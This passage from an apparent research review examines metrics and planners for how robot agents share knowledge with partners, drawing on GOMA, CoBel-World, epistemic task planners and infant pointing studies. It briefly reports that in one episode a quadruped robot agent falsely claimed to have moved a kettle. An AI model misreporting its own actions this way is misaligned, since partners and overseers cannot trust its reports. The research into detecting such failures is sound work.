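OC was 0.67 at the end of the costed episodes, which gives a base rate of 0.20. Robots that start in different rooms should have less in common earlier in an episode, so the base rate for a typical message was probably higher, which fits 0.43 better than 0.20. This isn't conclusive, because one robot may have seen much more than the other, or the robots may have sent most of their messages late.

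The score can reasonably include or exclude ungrounded mentions. Including them penalises a robot for naming things that don't exist, while excluding them isolates how the robot chooses among the things it knows. A single number that does both is hard to interpret, so it would be clearer to publish the score without ungrounded mentions next to the share of mentions that are ungrounded.

### Finding the mentions

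In the 60-message check by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, GPT-4.1 mini received the task instruction and both robots' world graphs along with the messages. It found far more references than the search for exact names did:

| | Exact names | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | 10 | 18 |
| Partner-novel | 10 | 17 |
| Known only to the partner | 1 | 3 |
| Ungrounded | 42 | 168 |
| Total | 63 | 206 |
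| Partner-novel share of all mentions | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Partner-novel share of mentions of things the sender had seen | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Most of the extra references were ungrounded, so the choice of method hardly changes the partner-novel share if ungrounded mentions are excluded, but halves it if they are included.

The effect also differs by channel. For the 11 costed messages in the sample, the partner-novel share of all mentions barely changed, from 0.175 with exact names to 0.182 with the language model. For the 49 free-channel messages, it fell from 0.130 to 0.046. A score that counts all mentions would make the free channel look even worse if the language model extracted them.

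The language model found every name that the program found. The two methods gave similar results for the messages that both could score, but there were only 14 of these. The program apparently found nothing to score in the other 46.

No person classified the messages, so the check shows how far two automatic methods agree, but not which is right. The language model may classify too many references as ungrounded. In the failed kettle episode, the humanoid honestly reported that it could not find a kettle, while the quadruped falsely claimed to have moved it. If neither robot had seen a kettle, both messages contain an ungrounded mention.

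*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) separates such cases in human conversation. It labels each reference in the MapTask corpus, in which one person describes a route to another and the two have slightly different maps that they can't show each other. It distinguishes asking whether the other person has a parked van from telling them to go past the parked van, because the question doesn't presuppose that there is one. A similar rule for robots could exempt questions and reports of failed searches. In the ten-object example, this would raise the score of a message that only asks about the four unseen objects from −0.11 to +0.27.

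A simpler way to detect prose references is to ignore the numbers in the simulator's object names, so that "spoon" matches spoon_3. Szlatincsán and colleagues do this when they check a robot's predictions of its partner's next action. For BSM, this method would detect "the lamp" without identifying which lamp the robot meant. A partner that had seen a different lamp would count as knowing about the one the robot meant.

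### Rooms and furniture

The average PARTNR episode in the study by Szlatincsán and colleagues has 11.7 rooms, 56.3 pieces of furniture and 5.4 objects. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the observation sets include rooms and furniture.

In that study, both agents know the layout of the house from the start. If the layout counts as seen, the base rate can hardly exceed 0.07 (5.4 out of 73.4 things), even when the sender has found every object and the partner none. Since a score can't fall below minus the base rate, the worst possible score would be about −0.07.

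The published scores of −0.085 and −0.232 are lower than that. So although the paper's formal definitions treat the whole layout as common to both robots, the robots in the May experiment can't both have had it in their observation sets from the start. The pineapple episode also suggests this, because the program classed neither the kitchen nor its counter as common ground.

If robots discover the layout as they go, furniture largely determines the base rate. Suppose the quadruped has seen three objects and six rooms with five pieces of furniture each, which makes 39 things. The humanoid has seen one of these objects and three of these rooms with their furniture, so 20 of the 39 things are partner-novel and the base rate is 0.51. The quadruped writes that it will bring the kettle, which the humanoid has not seen, to the kitchen counter, which both know. Of the three mentions (kettle, kitchen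 and counter), only the kettle is partner-novel, so the message scores 0.33 − 0.51 = −0.18.

Now suppose the humanoid had first walked through the other three rooms without opening the cupboards that hold the two objects it hasn't seen. Only those two objects would still be partner-novel, the base rate would be 0.05, and the same message would score +0.28. The humanoid would have seen more chairs and tables but would know no more about the kettle.

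A score that covers only objects would be +0.33 in both cases. It would also leave out messages about rooms the partner has not discovered, which can be useful. One compromise is to compute separate scores for objects and places.

### Objects or facts

Observation sets leave out locations, but the simulator records them. In Chang and colleagues' world graphs for PARTNR, each object has a position and states such as clean or powered on. A researcher could therefore score facts, such as "the kettle is on the laundry room shelf", instead of objects.

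In the ten-object example, suppose the only facts are the objects' current locations. The partner has seen six of the ten, but the sender moved two of those six while the partner was elsewhere. The partner lacks the current locations of six objects: the four it never saw and the two that moved. The sender tells the partner where the two moved objects are now.

Object-based scoring gives this message −0.40, the lowest possible score, because the partner has seen both objects before, while fact-based scoring gives it 1 − 0.60 = +0.40. The sender has done what a helpful bystander would do by telling Sally that the marble is now in the box, but object-based scoring counts the message as repetition.

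Many useful messages in a household are about changes to familiar objects. A PARTNR task has 4.7 conditions to satisfy on average, and most concern where objects are or what state they are in, so progress reports often describe such changes. The object-based score could therefore be too low for good STATUS and CORRECT messages.

A scoring program should be able to identify outdated beliefs in the simulator. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that only the two agents move objects or change their states, and that each records its own actions. So when the agents' records of an object differ, the more recent one is correct. The program could compare the partner's record with the current state of the house and count any difference as information the partner lacks.

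The researcher still has to choose which facts to include. Suppose the program also records whether each object is clean, and the partner knows this for the six objects it has seen. The partner then lacks ten of the twenty facts (the locations of six objects and the cleanliness of four). The base rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the score of the same message rises to +0.50. The program also has to work out which facts a sentence states, which is harder than finding names. A list of facts also doesn't show which ones the partner needs, though some robots with an explicit model of their partner do take this into account.

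### What the partner has been told

BSM uses the partner's observation set, so it doesn't count what the partner has only heard about. In the ten-object example, a sender could name the same unseen object in five messages. As long as the partner doesn't go to look at it, each message scores 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 and the average is also +0.60, although the partner learned of the object only from the first message.

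If the score used the partner's belief set instead, the first message would still score +0.60. The object would then count as known, which would lower the base rate to 0.30. Each of the four repeats would score −0.30, bringing the average to −0.12. This seems closer to what the score should measure, especially on the free channel, where robots often repeated themselves.

Belief sets cause a different problem because they also include ungrounded mentions. If the quadruped writes that it will look for lamp_0, the lamp enters the humanoid's belief set. When the quadruped later finds the lamp and reports it, the report doesn't count as new information. Ungrounded mentions were so common in the May experiment that this could happen often. Recording facts would help because "we need a lamp" and "the lamp is in the bedroom" would then count as different information.

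A listener can also be told something without accepting it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) applies this distinction, from Clark's work on conversation, to personal assistants. Of the 34 benchmarks it reviews, six test whether a system establishes common ground within a conversation. None tests whether a system acts only on arrangements that the user accepted in an earlier conversation and that still apply.

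For BSM, a researcher could count an object as known once the partner has acknowledged it. If the partner in the example replies after the second message, the first two messages score +0.60 each and the other three −0.30 each, for an average of +0.06. This rule would reward the sender for repeating itself until it gets an answer.

A listener can acknowledge an instruction and still misunderstand it. In one MapTask example from Li and colleagues, the person giving directions has two parked vans on the map, and the person following them has only one. When told to go to the parked van, the follower agrees but has the wrong van in mind. Such complete misunderstandings were rare among the corpus's 13,081 references, but a common cause was a landmark that appeared twice on one map and once on the other. Robots would have many chances to make the same mistake in a house with several lamps and dozens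 of similar tables.

### What the sender could have known

The simulator accurately records what the partner has seen, but the sender can't see that record. In the ten-object example, suppose the sender has evidence that the partner saw three of the six familiar objects, perhaps because the partner mentioned them. The partner found the other three alone and didn't mention them.

If the sender now names those three objects, the message scores −0.40, since the partner knows them all. But the sender's evidence suggested that seven of the ten objects were new to the partner, and measured against that evidence, the message scores 1 − 0.70 = +0.30. A sender that models its partner sensibly can therefore get the lowest possible score because its partner explored without the sender knowing.

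*MindDial*, a system for conversational agents, tracks the speaker's own belief, the speaker's prediction of the listener's belief, and the gap between them. BSM instead compares the speaker's knowledge with what the listener has actually seen. Using the robot's own prediction of the listener's belief would inflate the score, because a robot that wrongly believed its partner knew nothing would get credit for acting consistently on that mistake.

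A fairer method would work out what the available evidence supports. A program could count an object as known to the partner, from the sender's point of view, if the partner has mentioned it or had it in view while the two were in the same room. Szlatincsán and colleagues use a similar rule in one of their conditions, where an agent receives what its partner currently sees only while they share a room. This rule would not settle harder cases. If the partner says it has searched the bedroom, the sender can reasonably infer that it saw the bed, but may or may not infer that it looked underneath.

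Scoring messages against the partner's actual knowledge shows whether they told the partner anything new, while scoring them against the sender's evidence shows whether the sender chose sensibly.

### Averaging over messages

The overall score depends on the mix of message types. On the costed channel, PLAN messages scored −0.155 on average and STATUS messages +0.001. At those averages, a pair of robots that wrote eight PLAN messages and two STATUS messages would score −0.12 overall. A pair that wrote two PLAN messages and eight STATUS messages would score −0.03, even if it chose what to mention in the same way within each type.

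Long messages can also dominate the score if the researcher pools mentions across messages. In the ten-object example, suppose one message names a single new object and another names a different new object along with all six familiar ones. The first scores +0.60 and the second −0.26, for an average of +0.17. Pooling the mentions gives two partner-novel mentions out of eight, for a score of 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15.

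Timing also affects the score because the base rate falls as the robots explore. A sender that picks what to mention at random might make 30 mentions early on, when the base rate is 0.90, and 10 later, when it is 0.10. On average, 28 of the 40 mentions would be partner-novel, a share of 0.70. Subtracting the plain average of the two base rates, 0.50, would give this sender a score of +0.20. Comparing each mention with the base rate at the time it was made gives the correct score of zero.

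Scoring the two robots separately also makes sense. In the ten-object example, the partner always scores zero. If it writes as many messages as the sender, the pair averages +0.13 even when the sender averages +0.27.

Agents in PARTNR fall into different roles even when they run on the same model. Szlatincsán and colleagues compared the two agents across 32 combinations of model and available information. In 28 of them, the robot picked up its first object before the simulated human did. In 25, the simulated human did more of its planning after its partner had finished, probably because only it can clean, fill or switch things on, and these steps often come last. The two agents will therefore tend to have different things to report at different times, and averaging their scores could hide that one communicates well and the other poorly.

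### Working without simulator logs

Outside a simulator, somebody has to work out what the partner knows, and the obvious source is the conversation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested how well people and language models can do this with recordings of human teams.

In each recording, a searcher walked through a building while a director elsewhere, whose map had some deliberate errors, gave instructions by audio. The study used six conversations with 1,142 utterances and video from the searcher's head-mounted camera. Two students read the transcripts and noted, after each utterance, any change in what the searcher and the director believed, intended or had committed to. They also noted what each thought the other believed. Three language models did the same. To create a reference, two people repeated the exercise with the video.

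A language model then compared each set of notes with the reference and sorted the differences into four types: contradictions, omissions, unsupported beliefs (which the reference neither confirms nor rules out) and false beliefs. These are the numbers per 100 utterances:

| Notes written by | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84 | 34 | 20 | 0 |
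| o3-mini | 16 | 35 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82 | 81 | 132 | 2 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 71 | 0 | 39 | 0 |

The people added the fewest unsupported beliefs, but they seem to have made more errors overall than o3-mini or Gemma. That difference may be due to how the notes were judged, because each model judged its own notes and Claude judged the people's. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judgements for one conversation by hand, they found that 88% of the differences o3-mini had reported were real, compared with 79% for Gemma, 73% for Claude on its own notes, and 52% for Claude on the people's.

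Counting only the confirmed differences in that conversation changes the ranking. The people had 98, Gemma 147, o3-mini 155 and Claude 383. This is weak evidence that people are better at this, because the check covered only one of the six conversations and didn't look for differences the judges had missed. But it shows that a language model's count of such errors needs checking before anyone relies on it.

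Small errors of this kind can change a BSM score considerably. In the ten-object example, the message that names two new objects and one familiar one has a true score of +0.27. If an annotator wrongly decides that the partner knows one of the two new objects, the score drops to +0.03. If the annotator instead overlooks that the partner knows the familiar one, the score rises to +0.50.

The greater risk with transcripts is missing things the partner knows, because people and robots learn a lot by looking around and don't mention most of it. Anything the partner saw but didn't mention would count as new to it, so a sender that told the partner things it already knew would look more helpful than it was. A camera on the partner reduces this problem, although the partner may not have noticed everything the camera recorded.

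Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by controlling what each participant knows at the start. MapTask's designers drew both maps, so they knew that 132 of the 267 landmarks were identical on both and that 99 appeared on only one. Researchers could do the same with physical robots by loading a different map into each. Once the robots start to explore and talk, the researchers would again need a record of what each one sees and hears.

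## How do robots with an explicit model of their partner decide what to say?

Designers give some robots a separate estimate of their partner's beliefs and a rule that uses it to choose messages. This leaves less doubt about why these robots send a well-chosen message than there is with a language-model robot, which may have considered what its partner knows or may have been lucky. Studying these robots can't show whether language models form similar estimates on their own, but it helps to check a metric. A good metric should score their messages higher than those of a robot that ignores what its partner needs.

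### Comparing two plans

In *GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment), Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that helps a person with household tasks. The idea is that two helpers need to agree only about the parts of the house that matter for the goal.

The robot keeps a set of samples, each a guess at where the person believes things are. At each step, it updates the samples with what the person could have seen from where they are and anything it has just told them. It also guesses the person's goal from their actions and messages. A planning program then predicts what the person would do next under each sample, and the robot averages the predictions.

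Next, the robot takes a fact it is sure of, adds it to every sample, and runs the planner again. The value of sharing the fact *s* is the difference between the two predictions minus the cost of speaking, C:

R(share *s*) = KL( plan with *s* ‖ plan without *s* ) − C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P(*a*) is the probability that the person does *a* next once they know the fact, and Q(*a*) is the probability without it, then

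KL = sum over all actions *a* of P(*a*) × ln( P(*a*) / Q(*a*) )

Silence is worth zero, so the robot speaks only if the best available message is worth more than that.

Suppose a person wants to make tea, the robot has seen the kettle in the laundry room, and the penalty for speaking is 0.5. Anyone who knows where the kettle is will go straight there, so P is 1 for going to the laundry room and 0 for everything else. The divergence is then ln(1/Q), where Q is the chance that the person would have gone there without being told.

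| Situation | Q | KL | Value of speaking | Is the object new to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has no idea where the kettle is | 0.10 | 2.30 | +1.80 | Yes |
| The person has probably just seen it in the laundry room | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.39 | Probably not |
| The person wrongly thinks it is still on the counter | 0.01 | 4.61 | +4.11 | No |
| The robot could mention a vase in the bedroom instead | Same plan either way | 0 | −0.50 | Yes |

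The robot would speak in the first and third situations. BSM would instead favour speaking in the first and last, because the person has not seen those objects.

If the person's earlier plan gave the laundry room a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite, so the planner has to give every relevant action at least a small probability.

GOMA similarly values a question by how much the answer would change the robot's own plan. A robot that needs a fork and thinks the person has seen one may therefore ask where it is. BSM would count such a question against the robot.

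The robot estimates what the person believes about the house, but not what the person thinks the robot believes. It therefore doesn't represent common ground in Clark's full sense.

### New facts that nobody needs

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 25 scenarios such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. A planning program played the person. With GOMA's help, the program finished in 20.1 steps on average, a speed-up of 55.8%.

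This figure compares the pair with a person working alone, who would have needed about 31 steps. A silent assistant also beat the lone person, so some of the gain comes from simply having help, but GOMA did significantly better than the silent assistant.

Two of the other assistants could talk. One was CoELA, a language-model agent, which sent about three messages per episode, all about its own part of the task. After a request to help find a fork, for example, it would report that it had found one in a certain cabinet, but it never told the person when it had seen something they were looking for. CoELA dates from 2023, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current models.

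The other assistant, which Ying and colleagues call goal-agnostic, picked random facts about objects that the person didn't know about. It sent 5.4 messages per episode, most of them irrelevant. With the simulated person, it did slightly better than sending no messages, because it occasionally mentioned something useful.

Twelve people each completed five trials in an online version of the simulator, one alone and one with each kind of assistant. They stopped paying attention to the goal-agnostic assistant after too many irrelevant remarks, and it no longer did better than the silent one. They also rated it as communicating more than necessary. GOMA was again the fastest, although each condition had only twelve trials.

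The participants also thought that only GOMA understood their goal, even though CoELA inferred goals by the same method. Participants could judge an assistant's understanding only from what it said and did, and CoELA's messages did not show that it understood their goal.

The goal-agnostic assistant shows what is wrong with rewarding novelty alone. Every object it chose to mention was new to the person, so it would get the highest possible BSM score if the score covered only objects, and GOMA could do no better. Its messages do depend on what its partner knows, which it can test accurately, but it doesn't consider what the partner is trying to do.

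A simple repair is to count a mention only if it is both new to the partner and useful. Write D* for the partner-novel things that would improve the partner's plan, and use it in place of D, the set of all partner-novel things:

Usefulness-weighted score = |M ∩ D*| / |M| − |D*| / |Vₛ|

In the ten-object example, suppose the four objects the partner has not seen are a kettle, a vase, a cushion and a candle, and the task is to make tea. Only the kettle is useful, so the base rate falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

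| What the message names | BSM | Usefulness-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| The vase, the cushion and the candle | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| All four | +0.60 | +0.15 |

A version that scores facts instead of objects could also give credit for saying that a familiar kettle has moved.

It is hard to decide what counts as useful. A researcher with a simulator can run a planner from the partner's actual knowledge, once with the fact and once without it. If the partner is a language model, its next action varies from run to run, so the researcher would have to sample it many times in each condition. The result also depends on the planner. If the planner fails to find a sensible use for the candle, a helpful message will be scored as useless.

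GOMA's other test bed shows that badly timed messages can be worse than none. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks worked in separate rooms and were penalized if hot food cooled before the rest of the dish was ready. Ying and colleagues added the steps, the messages and the cold-food penalty into a total, where lower is better. The total was 72.0 with an assistant that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about the person's progress, 65.1 with a silent assistant and 58.1 with GOMA. Judging by the published averages, GOMA sent about three or four messages per dish.

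GOMA's predictions were unusually good because the simulated cook used the same planner that the robot used to predict it. GOMA wouldn't have this advantage in a real kitchen, where a cook may do things the planner doesn't expect.

### Facts that would spoil the plan

Other robots check whether a difference in beliefs would interfere with the task. In a system that Devin and Alami introduced in 2016, the robot does this during the task. It compares its own knowledge with its estimate of the person's knowledge, and speaks if the difference could endanger the shared plan. The system assumes that the robot can determine the person's mental state without error.

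Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, moved this reasoning into the planning stage, so the robot can foresee misunderstandings. Their planner separates facts a person can see on entering a room from facts a person can learn only by watching the action or hearing about it.

In one example, a person leaves the kitchen to fetch pasta while the robot salts the water and turns on the stove. The person will add the pasta only once both are done. On returning, they can see that the stove is on but can't see the salt in the water, so they might wait forever for the robot to add it. The robot therefore tells them about the salt but not the stove.

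The person knows neither fact while out of the room, so a planner that considered only novelty would treat the two facts alike. This planner distinguishes them because it also predicts what the person will soon find out without help.

This planner treats a difference in beliefs as relevant if it changes which actions the person could take or what those actions would do. When the planner finds a relevant difference, it lists every fact on which the two sets of beliefs differ. It tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on, until the remaining differences are no longer relevant. The robot therefore sends the fewest facts needed, and may leave the person with irrelevant false beliefs.

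Favier and colleagues tested the planner on the pasta task and on a task of filling boxes with balls, with 512 starting situations for each. The robot and the person began with different beliefs in 87.5% of these situations. The new planner always found a workable plan. An older version, which assumed that everyone instantly knew everything, succeeded in 21.8% of cases. Most of its failures came from actions that were impossible in the actual situation, and about a fifth came from somebody waiting for a step that was already done.

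Only about 62% of the new planner's plans included a message. In at least a quarter of all the plans, therefore, the robot and the person must have started with different beliefs but needed no message, mostly because the person would see the truth in time.

The 100% success rate comes from tests with no human participants, in which the planner knew the true state of the world and exactly how the person would update their beliefs. The older version was also a weak baseline because it could not handle differing beliefs during planning. The tests therefore show only that the method works when its assumptions hold. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends the method to cases where the robot and the person spend time apart and their beliefs diverge further.

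### From a different plan to a better one

GOMA and the planner from Favier and colleagues both look for messages that would change what the person does, but a changed plan isn't always better. Suppose the person is almost certain (probability 0.98) to fetch a kettle from a kitchen cupboard, and the robot knows of a second kettle that is just as close. If the message would make the person equally likely to fetch either kettle, the divergence is 1.27. With a penalty of 0.5 for speaking, the message is worth +0.77 under GOMA's rule, although it saves the person nothing.

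Ying and colleagues chose this measure as a stand-in for a message's effect on the whole task, which is hard to estimate. Favier and colleagues likewise say that their planner corrects any relevant difference without working out whether the difference would do harm.

*Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026) proposes valuing a message by how much it improves the result. Robots with different abilities work together, such as one that can only look down from above and one that can pick things up. Each robot predicts how well the team would do if it acted, sent a particular message, asked a question or stayed silent. It then subtracts a penalty for each option and chooses the one with the highest score. A message about the second kettle would be worth nothing, so the robot would stay silent.

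The value of a message depends on which robot receives it. A report that an object slipped out of a gripper matters a lot to a robot about to drive off with an empty basket, but may not matter to the robot overhead.

It also matters whose beliefs go into the prediction. Suppose the person thinks the kettle is on the counter, two steps away, when it is ten steps away in the laundry room. Jian's definition of useful evidence compares the best result the recipient expects before and after hearing it. Taken literally, this definition makes telling the person where the kettle is look harmful, because they expected to take two steps and now expect ten.

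The robot's rule for choosing messages avoids this problem because it uses the robot's own beliefs about the world. The robot can predict that a person who hears nothing will go to the counter, find it empty and then search the house, taking perhaps 20 steps. The message saves ten of those steps. A usefulness-weighted score should likewise compare what the partner would do with and without the message, but based on the true state of the house.

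Jian's design is unfinished. The simulator has completed two scripted deliveries, but it does not yet include the parts that handle beliefs and dialogue, so no results show whether the method works.

### Telling people what the robot intends

Sometimes the partner can see every object and still doesn't know what the robot is going to do. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, consider a worker in a warehouse who meets a robot and asks about its plan. The robot keeps a model of what the worker might think it is doing, and picks the steps that would make its actual plan seem most likely. In slightly simplified notation, the information gain of a sentence is

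gain = log₂( probability of the true plan after the sentence / probability before it )

If the worker thinks three plans are equally likely and all of them pass through the central corridor, "I will navigate to the central corridor" has a gain of zero. A sentence that fits the true plan and one other raises the probability the worker assigns to the true plan from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of 0.58 bits. Naming an exit door that only the true plan uses raises it to 1, a gain of 1.58 bits. A sentence about a step that isn't in the plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the method never chooses a false sentence.

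Ten people tried this on a computer screen. They saw a map with a robot and some coloured objects, read the robot's planned steps one at a time, and guessed which of three goals it had. The plans averaged about nine steps. When the most informative steps came first, participants guessed correctly 85% of the time after about two steps. They needed about half the plan to do as well when the steps came in reverse order, and nearly all of it when the steps came in the order the robot would carry them out.

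The robot usually began by saying which objects it would collect and which door it would leave by. These steps reveal the goal, and people can work out much of the rest from that.

BSM would score all of these messages at zero, because the participants could see all the objects from the start. Information gain could therefore be a better way to score PLAN messages, which had low BSM scores in the experiment by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür. But calculating it would require a list of the plans that the partner considers possible, and a household task may have far more than three.

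### Language models that write down beliefs

The systems so far rely on planners with a fixed list of actions, which is hard to supply for an ordinary home. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoBel-World, which uses language models for the reasoning instead. Each agent writes its beliefs in a simple formal language. If Bob tells Alice that he found an apple in the bedroom, she records her belief that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom.

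Before acting, each agent prompts its model to predict what its partner will do next. It then checks whether there is a fact that only one of them knows, and whether their plans conflict, such as both intending to search the same room. If it finds either problem, it sends a message with the missing fact and its own intention. Otherwise it continues with the task.

Wang and colleagues report that this cut communication by 64% to 79% compared with the strongest existing system. In a simulated transport task with GPT-4o, pairs of agents used about 900 tokens (word fragments) per episode to communicate, compared with about 2,500 for CoELA. They also moved slightly more of the objects (85.1% versus 80.7%). With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the published figures give a reduction of about 60%. The counts cover only communication, so they don't show whether the extra reasoning about beliefs offset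 the reduction.

In a second set of household tasks, the full system took 51 steps on average, compared with 55 without the formal language and 68 without the part that updates and predicts beliefs. That part seems to matter, but it predicts both the state of the house and the partner's intentions, and the test removed both predictions together. The experiment therefore can't show how much the partner model contributed by itself.

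It is also less clear what such an agent takes into account than it is with GOMA, where the robot's samples enter a formula that determines what it says. CoBel-World puts the written beliefs in a prompt, and the language model could ignore them. Researchers can at least read the beliefs and check whether they are correct.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps more of the calculation outside the language model. A person and a robot build something together while looking at it from different sides, and the robot doesn't know what the person's side should look like. For each possible goal, the language model predicts what the person would do, and a second step checks how well the prediction fits what the person has done. The system turns the results into a probability for each goal, which it passes to the planner and the part that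 handles conversation.

### Whether the partner believes the message

GOMA and Favier and colleagues both assume that the person accepts whatever the robot tells them, but people are often more sceptical. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had online participants turn a table with a robot that preferred the opposite direction. The robot modelled how willing the person was to go along with its actions or instructions, but not what the person knew.

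All the participants eventually switched to the robot's way of doing the task when it could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", compared with 60% when it could only act. Another version of the robot could say that it thought it knew the best way, but this had no comparable benefit because many people doubted the claim and had no way to check it.

Jian's design would allow for such doubts by having each robot treat messages as only partly reliable evidence. In the failed kettle episode, the humanoid accepted the quadruped's false claim that the kettle was in the entryway. Suppose the humanoid had instead started with a 10% belief that the claim was true, and had given 60% weight to the message being reliable and 40% to it carrying no information. In a simplified version of Jian's formula, its belief would have risen to only 31%, and it might have gone to check.

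Saying as little as possible may also be risky. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrongly believed they had common ground with robots that put little effort into communication, but reached real common ground with robots that revealed how they represented the situation. A robot that speaks only when its partner model finds a problem can't correct a misunderstanding the model has missed, but an occasional redundant message could reveal it.

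The experiments on GOMA, CoBel-World and the planner by Favier and colleagues all ran in software, and participants in the other two user studies also saw their robots on a screen. A physical robot would have to use camera images to estimate what a person has noticed, without simulator data on which way the person was facing or which cupboards they had opened.

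## Do messages change when only the partner's knowledge is changed?

BSM scores are calculated from logs, so they can show only that a sender's mentions match what its partner doesn't know, which can happen by accident. For example, a robot might always report the last three objects it found, whoever it is talking to. Its partner probably hasn't seen them yet because the finds are recent. In the ten-object example, if all three are among the four objects the partner hasn't seen, the message gets the highest possible score, +0.60, even though the robot ignored its partner.

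A researcher could detect this by replaying the same moment with one change. The house, the task, the sender's observations and the conversation so far stay the same, but this time the partner has already seen the three objects. The robot that reports its latest finds will send the same message again, and the score will drop to −0.10. A robot that takes its partner into account should mention something else, or nothing. This is a knowledge intervention, an experiment that changes only what the partner knows and holds the rest of the situation fixed. For any one object, the result is a simple difference:

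effect = (share of runs in which the sender mentions the object when the partner has not seen it) − (share of runs in which the sender mentions it when the partner has)

For the robot that reports its latest finds, the effect is zero.

The sender needs some sign of what its partner knows. If the partner saw the kettle while the sender was elsewhere and never mentioned it, even an ideal sender would behave the same way whether or not the partner knew where it was. The partner also has to behave the same way in both versions until the sender speaks. A humanoid partner that doesn't know where the kettle is will wander around opening cupboards, and a sender could learn to respond to that behaviour without considering what the partner knows.

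A sender could also just repeat its message until its partner does the right thing. An ignorant partner takes longer to do that, so it would receive more messages. Dogs and great apes often signal like this, as Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024) point out in *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*.

None of the experiments on language-model robots described so far changed only the partner's knowledge. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür varied the channel and the prompt, and Szlatincsán and colleagues varied how much each robot learned about the house. The best examples of changing only the partner's knowledge come from research on infants and apes, who can't answer the questions in verbal false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test.

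### Infants who point for someone else

Tauzin and colleagues tested whether 18-month-olds adjust their pointing to what an adult knows. Two toys stood on a table between the infant and an experimenter, one behind the other. One did something fun and the other did nothing. The experimenter asked, "Where is it? Show it to me!" and took whichever toy the infant pointed to.

When the fun toy was behind the dull one, an ordinary point could seem to pick out the dull one. To make clear which toy they meant, infants had to raise an arm and point over the nearer toy, or point from the side. Tauzin and colleagues call these "modified points". In a first experiment, 24 infants and the experimenter could see both toys the whole time. The infants made this extra effort more often when an ordinary point would have been ambiguous. They modified 68% of their points when the fun toy was behind the other,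 9% when it was in front, and 24% when it stood alone in the far position.

In the second experiment, with 48 infants, one experimenter put the toys on the table, covered them with identical cups and left the room. About three seconds later, either she came back or a second experimenter, who had not seen where the toys went, came in. When the first experimenter returned, 48% of the infants' pointing gestures were toward the fun toy, compared with 70% when the second experimenter came in.

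This comparison changes more than the partner's knowledge, because the uninformed partner is also a different person from the one who has just left. Infants might point more carefully for anyone who has just arrived. The third experiment, with another 48 infants, avoided this problem by having the same experimenter leave and return in both conditions. A colleague swapped the toys under the cups either before she left or while she was out. In the second case she came back with a false belief about where the fun toy was, as Sally does. The infants pointed to the fun toy 75% of the time when the experimenter was misinformed and 51% of the time when she was informed.

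The infants also changed the way they pointed:

| What the partner knew | Modified points, fun toy behind | Modified points, fun toy in front |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: nothing about the location | 37% | 13% |
| Second experiment: the correct location | 24% | 25% |
| Third experiment: an outdated location | 54% | 13% |
| Third experiment: the correct location | 20% | 18% |

(The paper prints the last row under the label for the misinformed partner, apparently by mistake.)

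When the partner did not know where the fun toy was, infants changed how they pointed mainly if it was behind the other toy. When she did know, the toy's position made almost no difference to how they pointed.

The infants pointed to the wrong cup about half the time when their partner was informed. This is strange because she took whatever they pointed to, so a careless point lost them the toy. Tauzin and colleagues suggest that the infants understood her question as asking whether anything had changed while she was out, and made little effort because nothing had. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

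Some evidence also suggests that infants distinguish a misinformed partner from an ignorant one. An ignorant partner will find the toy half the time by guessing, while a misinformed one will always choose the wrong cup. The infants pointed correctly slightly more often for the misinformed partner (75% compared with 70%), but this comparison was exploratory, used different groups of infants, and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046). The results also apply mainly to infants who point readily, because Tauzin and colleagues excluded another 21 infants from the second experiment and 28 from the third, nearly all for pointing in fewer than four trials.

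BSM in its published form would miss the effect in the third experiment, because it doesn't take account of where things are.

### Choosing which object to point out

*Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States* (Meng and Hashiya, 2014) gave infants a choice closer to what BSM measures. Sixteen infants aged 13 to 18 months each shared one toy with an experimenter and a similar toy with their mother while the experimenter was away. The experimenter then sat facing the infant, and both toys appeared in windows behind her, where she could not see them. She chatted but didn't ask about the toys.

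The infants had looked at each toy for about 52 seconds while playing, but in 66% of the trials in which they pointed, they pointed first to the toy that was new to the experimenter. Since one of the two toys was new to her, the base rate was 0.50, and the infants' BSM score would be +0.16. Which toy the experimenter knew varied from trial to trial, so a general preference for one of the toys can't explain the result.

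The infants' choices do not seem to reflect a preference for the toy they had played with alongside their mother. Meng and Hashiya tested this with 16 other infants, who had the same two play sessions but then faced a different experimenter who knew neither toy. These infants chose the toy from the session with their mother 51% of the time. The infants in the first group also did not seem to be asking for the toy, since they pointed again in only 4 of 64 trials and reached for it in 8.

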